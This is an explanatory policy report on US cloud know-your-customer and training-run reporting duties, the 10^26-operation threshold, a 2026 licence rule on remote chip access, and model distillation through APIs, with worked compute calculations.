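# Cloud reporting duties for large AI training runs and the transfer of capabilities through model APIs

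## Renting chips and buying answers: two ways to build a capable model

Cloud reporting duties require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers and to tell a government when one of them trains a very large artificial intelligence (AI) model. An American executive order set out such duties in October 2023, and other rules and proposals have followed. They are based on the observation that building a powerful model takes an enormous amount of computation, and that most developers rent it.

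A developer can also get a powerful model, or something close to one, by paying for access to a competitor's model, collecting its answers in bulk and training its own model on them. Engineers call this distillation. American AI companies accuse several Chinese developers of doing it on a large scale, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

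### Training and inference

These models are neural networks. Each consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. During training, a developer runs huge quantities of text through the network in tokens, which are pieces roughly the length of a short word. At each step, software compares the network's prediction of the next token with the actual one and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model its broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by training it to imitate good solutions or by rewarding it for solving hard problems. Anyone who has the finished parameters can then run the model to produce answers, which is called inference.

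A training run takes vastly more computation than a single answer, but popular products give billions of answers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged that inference already used most of the world's AI computing. The split can be more even at a leading laboratory. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts OpenAI's computing in 2025 at roughly half research and training and half inference. The institute also estimated that most of OpenAI's research and training computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The run that a regulator would want reported therefore uses only part of a large laboratory's chips.

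### What the customer gets

Large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips wired together in a data centre, and a developer must either own or rent them. Even leading developers commonly rent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies that rent hardware to such developers.

Customers usually rent chips through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the compute provider supplies the machines, building, electricity, cooling and network, and the customer installs whatever software it likes. The customer can train a model from scratch, retrain one it has downloaded, run a public chatbot or simulate the weather. It owns any model parameters it produces and can copy them and take them elsewhere.

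Access through an API, the programming interface to a hosted model, is a much narrower purchase than renting chips. The customer sends a query, and the provider runs the model on chips it chooses and returns text, usually at a price per token. The customer never holds the model's parameters and cannot run other software on the machine. Some providers sell tools for customising a model, but on their own terms.

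The distinction affects what any rule would cover. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving compute providers a formal role in AI regulation. It defines a compute provider as any company that offers hardware and leaves customers enough freedom to decide how to use it. The definition excludes services that offer ready-made models, though the paper notes that similar oversight could help if a government wanted to regulate those services too.

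Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities because the outputs reflect them. Much distillation is ordinary and permitted. Developers distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools for this. The contested practice is output harvesting, in which a customer violates the provider's terms by collecting answers in bulk for distillation.

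Harvesting differs from stealing a model's weights. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model and can run it at once on suitable hardware. A harvester uses the same API as paying customers and gets only the model's answers. The harvester must still pay to train a student model on those answers, and the student may match the teacher on some tasks but fall well short on others. American developers have spent heavily on cybersecurity and on programmes against disloyal insiders, but CNAS points out that harvesting bypasses both because it requires no access to the weights.

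### Counting a training run

Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of operations it takes, where each operation is one multiplication or addition of two numbers. Operations are usually abbreviated as FLOP, for floating-point operations. FLOP measures a total, like kilometres driven, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in operations per second.

For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

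training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the two passes that each token makes through the network. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with scale, uses the same derivation, with extra terms for the architecture.

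A small example comes from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, needs

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, can perform close to 10^15 operations per second at its peak. A thousand of them running at 40% of that speed would finish the job in a little over two days. The best-known legal threshold for reporting is 10^26 operations, about 1,300 times as many as the job requires.

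Both factors matter, and a parameter count alone is a poor measure of a run's size. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists two models with 8 billion parameters each. One was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took 4.8 × 10^22 operations. The other, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.7 × 10^24. Some models, called "mixture-of-experts" models, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those active parameters.

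This formula is crude, but it is accurate enough for thresholds that are a factor of ten apart. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 given by a calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts.

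The same total can be calculated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the duration of the run, and the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve, which is typically 20 to 60% in language-model training. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1. At 40% of peak speed, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree within a factor of two. Having both is useful to a regulator because the parameter method requires facts that only the developer holds, while a compute provider knows how many chips it rented out and for how long.

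Inference needs only the forward pass, so it uses about 2 operations per parameter per token. A 1,000-token answer from the largest Llama 3.1 model therefore takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, which one H100 could do in less than a second at its theoretical peak speed. Training the model took about as many operations as generating 47 billion such answers.

### Why regulators turned to computing power

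Developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, and a government could in principle regulate any of these. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for choosing chips: a government can detect them, it can keep people from using them, it can measure what they do, and their supply chain has very few producers. Data and algorithms have none of these properties to the same degree. Once somebody publishes a dataset or a method, anyone can easily copy it. A chip that is busy with one customer's work, by contrast, cannot do another's, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off.

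This matters because the historical record suggests that a model's ability depends heavily on computing power. Up to 2024, the computation used to train notable models doubled about every six months, and more computation reliably improved performance. Erben and colleagues add two practical reasons for basing regulation on computing power. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, which gives a regulator time to react, and large runs are expensive, so the burden of regulation falls on companies that can afford it.

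A few companies make the most advanced AI chips, and a few own most of the world's AI computing power. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe a supply chain in which the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. A duty that binds a handful of American companies can therefore cover most of the world's AI computing power.

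The largest data centres are hard to conceal because of their size. One that draws a gigawatt uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, and its chillers and cooling towers show up on satellite images. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes how researchers estimate a site's capacity from such images and from building permits. A site's power use may also show what kind of work it is doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a site's electricity supply and concludes that an external meter could pick out large synchronised training runs, and that hiding them would be expensive.

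Satellite detection is reliable only for large installations. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, and expect the search for hidden sites to become unmanageable as the relevant size shrinks. Epoch AI's researchers also concede, in a passage that appears in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that even after a perfect analysis of a datacenter "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". The company that rents out the chips does know its customer, which is the main reason for placing duties on it.

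The number of operations used in training is an imperfect measure of a model's ability. Sastry and colleagues called training computation only a high-level proxy for ability, and by 2025 Erben and colleagues thought the tie between pre-training and ability had loosened. They list training data that comes from other models among the causes. Such data is hard to audit because an inspector who reads a dataset may be unable to tell which passages a model wrote, or which model wrote them. If a closed model behind an API wrote them, the developer's own hardware records don't include the computation it used.

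### Who sees what

Five parties take part in these transactions, and each has different information about them. In the table below, the row for compute providers follows Heim and colleagues, and the row for model providers follows CNAS.

| Party | What it can see | What usually stays out of its view |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | The buyer, and the number and type of chips | Who rents the chips later, and for what work |
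| Compute provider | Billing details, the number of chips in use, the duration, basic measurements of the hardware | The customer's code and data |
| Model provider | Queries and answers, account and payment details, network addresses, patterns of use over time | Queries to other providers, and what the customer does with the answers |
| Customer | Its own code, data and finished model, and the answers it buys | The teacher's weights |
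| Regulator | Whatever the other parties report, plus public traces such as permits and satellite images | Most of what happens on the chips or passes through the API |

One company often has several roles. Google and Meta train models on their own chips, which makes each both provider and customer. Heim and colleagues would extend the duties to such internal use so that nobody could escape them by relabelling their use as internal. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips and also sell access to models, including other companies' models. When a customer queries Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. Amazon promises customers that it does not share their inputs and outputs with the models' developers.

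A cloud company may thus have a customer's queries in one department and its chip rental records in another, with privacy commitments that limit its use of either. Regulators face a harder case when the customer buys answers from one company and rents chips from another, or trains the student model on its own chips. The model provider then has a record of the text but not of the training, and any compute provider has a record of the training but not of where the text came from. If the law places the reporting duty on the company that rents out the chips, capabilities gained from another model's answers may go unnoticed.

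## The duty to identify customers and report training runs

Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, American banks must verify who their customers are, find out who controls a company that opens an account, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed the same duties for companies that rent out AI chips.

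Egan and Heim started from a gap in export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and no law required the provider to verify the customer's identity. Egan and Heim advised against closing the gap with a ban. Once a seller has shipped a chip, nobody can recall it or control its use, whereas a compute provider knows how much each customer uses and can cut off access at any time. A ban would give up that advantage and push customers towards providers outside American control.

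The scheme would apply only to very large customers. Egan and Heim set its threshold in total operations because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. An H100 chip can perform at most about 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour. They suggested starting at the level of leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Outside researchers put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, or at least 5.6 million H100-hours. Only a handful of developers used that much in 2023. Government and industry would revise the threshold as training methods improved, and providers would set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. They expected few borderline cases, since most customers would either stay far below the threshold or plan to exceed it from the start.

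A provider would have to identify each customer above the threshold, along with its directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). It would also ask what the computing was for and watch for changes in use. It would report to the government only those customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim suggest warning signs such as appearing on a sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing than current leading models need. An ordinary American developer could therefore pass the checks without the government hearing of its training run.

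The threshold also measures rented computing rather than training. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as many operations as the training run that produces it. A company that rents chips only to serve a busy chatbot could also exceed the threshold, although Egan and Heim left the oversight of inference to later work. The provider would have to ask customers what the computing is for, and it has limited means of checking their answers.

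Banking also shows how reporting duties can fail. Banks largely neglected theirs from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers then began splitting transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring, which is now a crime. A developer could likewise spread a project over several accounts or several cloud companies. Each company can look for linked accounts among its own customers, but companies would have to compare records to catch a developer who uses several of them. Egan and Heim wanted the antitrust authorities to issue guidance on sharing these records, because competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other.

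### Two executive orders and the 10^26 threshold

The identity check began with *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which Donald Trump signed on the last full day of his first term. The order dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators can obtain records. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but it does not mention AI.

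In section 4.2 of Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), President Biden directed Commerce to propose a second reporting rule, this one covering training runs. American IaaS providers would have to report when a foreign person used their service to train a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". They would also have to obtain such reports from foreign resellers, which rent American cloud capacity and rent it out to their own customers.

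The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from this order. Section 4.2 gives no derivation for the number, which was about five times outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute. The threshold appears in two separate duties. One required developers of models above it, including American developers, to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The order also required anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster to report its location and capacity. It defined such a cluster as machines in a single data centre, connected at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

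Until Commerce set its own conditions, the order's reports about foreign customers covered a model only if it required more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. At the H100 speed used earlier, such a cluster takes about 100,000 chips. Running at 40% of peak, they would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. A developer renting 20,000 H100s in a data centre that held no others could perform the same number of operations in nearly five months, but the run would not count because the cluster was too small.

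### The identity check in the 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, proposed the rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) to carry out both orders.

The duties apply to any "United States person" that offers an IaaS product, including an American company that only resells one. Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies are exempt, as several commenters had requested in 2021, but a subsidiary that resells its parent's service would seem to count as a foreign reseller.

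The rule defines an IaaS product as a service that supplies basic computing capacity, such as processors, disk space or network connections, and lets customers install and run programs of their own choice, which the rule calls software that is "not predefined". The definition includes free trials, virtual servers, and whole machines rented to one customer. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the rule has no minimum size, so it covers a student abroad who rents one small server for an afternoon as well as a foreign AI company with 50,000 chips.

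Each provider must write and follow a customer identification programme. The provider must first determine whether a customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the rule does not apply to the account. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it, so the checks still apply to a company registered in Delaware if a foreign investor holds a third of its shares.

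For foreign customers and owners, the provider must collect a name, an address, payment details, an email address, a telephone number and the network addresses used to reach the account. Before opening the account, it must verify their identity, with documents or by other means, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they are. The programme must also set out what happens when verification fails. The provider keeps the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it, and certifies its programme to Commerce every year. On the annual form, the provider states how many foreign accounts remain unverified and what tools it uses to detect large training runs.

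The United States cannot regulate foreign resellers as directly, so the proposal regulates them through their American suppliers. A provider may deal only with resellers that run their own customer identification programme, and it must give Commerce a copy of that programme within ten days of a request. A provider that knows a reseller has failed to fix a problem must end the relationship within 30 days.

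### When a training run must be reported

The proposal defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This covers both pre-training and fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model), again with no minimum. But a provider must report a transaction by or for a foreign person only if it "results or could result in" the training of a large model with the cyber potential described in Order 14110.

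The proposal gives no number for "large". Commerce intended to publish the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules that it could update as technology changed. It mentioned a threshold for the computing power used to "pre-train" a model as one possibility. The proposal's examples interpret "transaction" broadly. An American cloud company that invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits must report if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits for a covered model. A run that starts too small to report becomes reportable if changes during the run make the model meet the conditions.

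The duty depends on the provider's "knowledge", a term the proposal takes from export-control law. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and regulators can infer it when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A provider that rents 50,000 connected chips to a foreign AI laboratory would have difficulty claiming ignorance on the grounds that it never asked what they were for. The standard is less demanding when the provider has few clues, for instance when a customer's order is small or comes through a reseller.

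A provider has 15 days to file its report. A foreign reseller has 15 days to report to its American supplier, which must pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Besides the customer's identity and payment details, the report contains:

- the estimated number of operations in the run, with its expected start and end dates;
- information on training practices, including the main type of AI chip;
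- the policies that protect the finished model's weights;
- any security incidents in the past four years that exposed weights or source code.

A provider would have to get much of this information from the customer. The form does not specifically require the provider to report where the training data came from or whether another model generated it. Commerce could seek these details in a follow-up, since the proposal lets it request more information about national security risks, but it would first need a reason to ask.

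After filing a report, the provider can continue the run without permission. Commerce can separately restrict or prohibit accounts for a foreign person or a whole country, but only after finding that they use American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. Providers would then have at least 180 days to comply, which is longer than the 67 days Meta's Llama 3.1 run would have taken at the rate calculated earlier.

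Providers face more immediate penalties. The maximum civil penalty per violation is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the rental would cost about $140 million, so failing to report the run could cost the provider about $280 million. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals.

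### An API customer and a fine-tuning customer

If a foreign company paid for a leading model through an API, sent it ten million questions and stored the answers, no compute provider would check the company under Egan and Heim's scheme. The company buys text rather than chip-hours, and the compute provider's customer is whoever serves the model. Generating ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each with a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1 would also take only about 8 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of 10^26.

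The proposed rule leads to the same result. An API customer cannot run its own software, so the service falls outside the definition of IaaS.

One passage in Commerce's explanation makes this less certain. It extends the definition to all services in which the consumer contracts for access to hardware that someone else controls, including content delivery networks and proxy services. Customers of those services don't usually install much software either, so a regulator might try to apply the same reading to a hosted model. That would be a stretch, because the text of the rule keeps the condition about software that is not predefined. Some commenters had also asked Commerce in 2021 to leave out providers that offer only finished software or development platforms. Even if an API did count as IaaS, the provider would only have to check customers' identities. Asking a finished model questions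 does not train it, so there would be no training run to report.

The case changes if the company rents chips. Say it downloads the largest Llama 3.1 model and fine-tunes it on one billion tokens of text. By the rule of thumb this takes

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 operations,

which 128 H100s could perform in about 13 hours. Egan and Heim's scheme would again miss it, since the job is some 8,000 times smaller than their suggested threshold. Under the proposed rule, the provider would have to verify the company's identity, because it is a foreign customer that runs its own software on rented machines. The fine-tuning is also plainly "training".

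It is less clear whether the provider must file a report. The job is far too small if the limit applies only to the customer's own run. But the proposal's definition describes a type of model, and the interim test in Order 14110 likewise concerned the operations that a model "requires", so the original training might count too. Llama 3.1 would stay below 10^26 operations even then. A downloaded model that had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to pre-train would exceed the limit, and a day's fine-tuning might be reportable if the cluster was large enough. The report form suggests that only the customer's run counts, since the provider must state the operations used in the training run. Commerce left the choice to its interpretive rules.

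Many model providers also offer fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads data and the provider does the training. In one of the proposal's examples, an American company that trains a large model for a foreign company has to report. That would cover hosted fine-tuning of a sufficiently large model, but only if the company doing it is an IaaS provider.

### Objections to the proposal

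Industry groups objected most to the identity check. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that it relies on criminals to be truthful about their identity and location, which they can easily falsify. The Chamber also noted that in 2023 intruders took an average of 62 minutes to move from the first machine they compromised to others on the network. It argued that paperwork collected at sign-up would do little to stop such fast attacks and might draw effort away from better defences.

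In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but thought the rule would fail to achieve it. Customers would have to hand over sensitive documents, such as scans of identity papers, in unsecured form. ITIF doubted that investigators would find the information useful and expected the rule to make American cloud companies less competitive.

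Commerce had heard similar complaints in 2021, when it received 21 comments on how to carry out Order 13984, and it had made some concessions. The Bureau of Industry and Security let each provider design its checks around its own size, products and risks. It dropped the national identification numbers that the order had called for, because commenters considered them burdensome and unnecessary. It accepted that some companies would face real costs, and estimated that 692 providers would each spend 184 hours instructing foreign resellers and processing reports from and about them.

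The largest concession was an exemption from the identity check for providers with an approved programme for detecting and stopping abuse. Commerce would look favourably on providers that joined a consortium to analyse signs of abuse across companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* also recommends a consortium, and describes how attackers open, use and abandon accounts before anyone can investigate. Exempt providers would still have to report large training runs.

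The Chamber's objection is strong when the customer is a hacker who needs one cheap server for an hour, but much weaker when it is a developer who needs tens of thousands of connected chips for months. Egan and Heim point out that customers usually negotiate orders of this size with a sales team, and that the provider already has an interest in making sure it will be paid. A false name on a web form would not be enough to place such an order, but a customer might still avoid scrutiny by using a shell company with hidden owners or by splitting its order.

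The worry about competitiveness applies to both kinds of customer. Some commenters told Commerce that foreign buyers would move to cloud companies based elsewhere. Because of that risk, Egan and Heim wanted the United States to agree on similar checks with its allies, modelled on the international standards that govern banks.

### After the revocation of Order 14110

Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. The revocation removed the instruction to require reports of foreign training runs and the extension of identity checks to foreign resellers. It did not affect Trump's Order 13984, so the basis for checking the identity of American providers' foreign customers remained.

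Commerce does not appear to have used it to finish the rule. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the end of the comment period on 29 April 2024 as the latest event for the proposal.

California nearly enacted its own cloud duty in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill defined a large cluster in nearly the same way as Order 14110. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the cluster's operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. Covered models were generally those that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

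The bill covered foreign and American customers alike. The operator would not have sent routine reports to the state, but it would have had to keep its records for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request. It would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any of its machines that a customer was using to train or run models. These duties would not have applied to the API customer or the fine-tuning customer described above, because neither rents enough computing power to train a covered model from scratch.

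The state laws that did pass, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, regulate the developers of large models, not the companies that rent chips to them. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

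## The 2026 licence rule for rented computing capacity

In November 2026 the federal government resumed regulating rented chips, this time by requiring licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre. Broadly, a company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad that provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts to serve such customers.

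The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the text as an interim final rule, which took effect on publication on 19 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. The rule uses "super intelligence" (SI) wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term.

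### From chip exports to remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the October 2022 controls on chip sales to China. Sellers now also needed a licence to send chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company could therefore no longer buy H100s unless the seller had a licence. But the rule did not expressly address a Malaysian data centre that bought the chips and rented them to that subsidiary.

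Companies had good reason to think such rentals were legal. The Bureau had advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the leading importers of advanced AI chips. A legal commentary in the National Law Review (2026) attributes many of these imports to data centres serving Chinese customers, and some, probably, to smuggling.

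In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the destination. It also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and it never enforced it. Guidance from the same month advised exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts more closely. The November 2026 rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights.

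In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau explicit power over cloud access. The bill has not become law, and the Bureau acted without it.

### How section 744.24 works

The new requirement, in section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, applies to anyone who exports a covered item, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. They need a licence if they have "knowledge" that the item is destined for a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to or for companies from the listed countries. TPP is the export-control measure of a chip's speed, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips.

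Covered items include advanced AI chips such as the H100, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. This section does not cover high-bandwidth memory shipped separately. American export rules often exempt foreign products with a small share of American content, but a company that knows of the prohibited use can't rely on that exemption here. A server assembled in Taiwan around Nvidia chips therefore remains covered.

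The listed countries are those under an American arms embargo, plus Macau. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese group that signs the contract through a subsidiary in Dubai still counts.

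The words "to or for" extend the requirement to indirect customers. A Singaporean firm might rent chips in a Malaysian data centre to train a model for a company in Shanghai. The data centre would then be providing computing power for the Shanghai company, even if it had never dealt with that company.

Separate sites count together if they are "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a single whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by giving a Chinese customer 400 H100s at each of two linked sites. The definition does not clearly cover a customer that rents 400 H100s from each of two unconnected companies. Neither company would exceed the threshold, so a customer may still be able to avoid the rule by splitting its rentals.

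"Knowledge" has the same meaning as in the January 2024 proposal, but the new rule specifies more of what sellers must find out. A chip seller must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of its customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Chip sellers used to have little reason to ask who would rent the chips later, but they can now lose a sale if they don't find out.

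The licence requirement also applies after the chips are delivered. Suppose a data centre in Norway buys 5,000 H100s for European customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The rule treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, although no chip has moved. Whoever holds the chips must obtain the licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Sellers that ship chips without a licence must warn the buyer about this requirement.

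A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to listed companies must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and notes that applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it probably includes anything above 12,000,000 TPP.

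The section exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese online retailer could still rent chips to decide which shoes to show a customer, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to the Bureau. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. Katten found that one passage of the Bureau's explanation contradicts the exemption by giving operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

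The Bureau allows no general licence exceptions, but it reviews applications case by case. This review is more generous than its policy on direct chip sales to Chinese companies, which it presumes it will refuse for all but some lower-performance chips. A Chinese company may therefore still be able to rent large amounts of computing capacity on chips it cannot buy.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau sees a high risk of smuggling there. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on the chips and the parties involved, but section 744.24 still applies to them. An American cloud company could therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a licence and then need one before renting a large number of them to a Chinese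 customer.

### What 12,000,000 TPP means in chips

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP.

Multiplying by the bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on the same scale. The H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each operation then counts half as much, so the result is the same. Dividing the threshold by this figure gives

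12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

so the 758th H100 takes a data centre over the limit. The National Law Review commentary made the same conversion for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
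| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This threshold is low for large-scale AI. At $2 an hour per chip, 758 H100s would cost about $13 million a year to rent. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The 10 megawatts in the May 2025 guidance would power about 10,000 H100s. A group of 758 needs less than one megawatt, which is far too little to find reliably by satellite.

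The calculation gets harder when a data centre has several Chinese customers. If two unrelated companies rent 500 H100s each, neither reaches 8 million TPP, but together they use 15.8 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule is unclear on whether to combine their totals, and warns operators that they will need to measure TPP across all their customers. Katten advises tracking it for each customer group, which would leave both companies below the threshold.

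### Permission instead of a report

Order 14110 and the proposal that followed it concerned the total number of operations in a training run, whereas Section 744.24 concerns the number of operations per second that a data centre makes available. A capacity of 12,000,000 TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips with that capacity, running at 40% of peak, would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese company could therefore need a licence for its chips long before it trained a model close to the size that Order 14110 would have made reportable.

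The difference also matters for short jobs. A Chinese company that rents 20,000 H100s for one day can perform about 7 × 10^23 operations at the same 40% utilisation, less than 1% of 10^26. But its capacity is 26 times the licence threshold, which does not specify a length of access.

The condition applies even if the customer doesn't train a model. For example, a Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s abroad to run a finished chatbot is subject to it. In its explanation, the Bureau mentions both training and running advanced models as uses it wants to prevent.

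Unlike a provider under a reporting duty, the seller or data centre must wait for permission, which the Bureau can refuse. But the rule does not give the government a register of training runs. None of the conditions in section 744.24 depends on how many operations a run took, what data the developer used or whether another model generated that data. A customer that stays below the capacity threshold can train for as long as it likes without anyone having to apply for a licence under this section.

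### Chips inside the United States

The National Law Review commentary concludes that the control does not cover data centres in the United States, although the Bureau describes it as applying to data centres "wherever located". Chips installed in an American data centre have not left the country, so they have not been exported, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. The section's notes also refer to the "foreign data center".

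A Chinese company could therefore rent 50,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, while renting 758 in Malaysia would require a licence. Other restrictions, such as sanctions on a particular company, might still block the deal. The unfinished January 2024 proposal would have covered such a customer. The licence rule does little to fill the gap that Egan and Heim identified in the American cloud.

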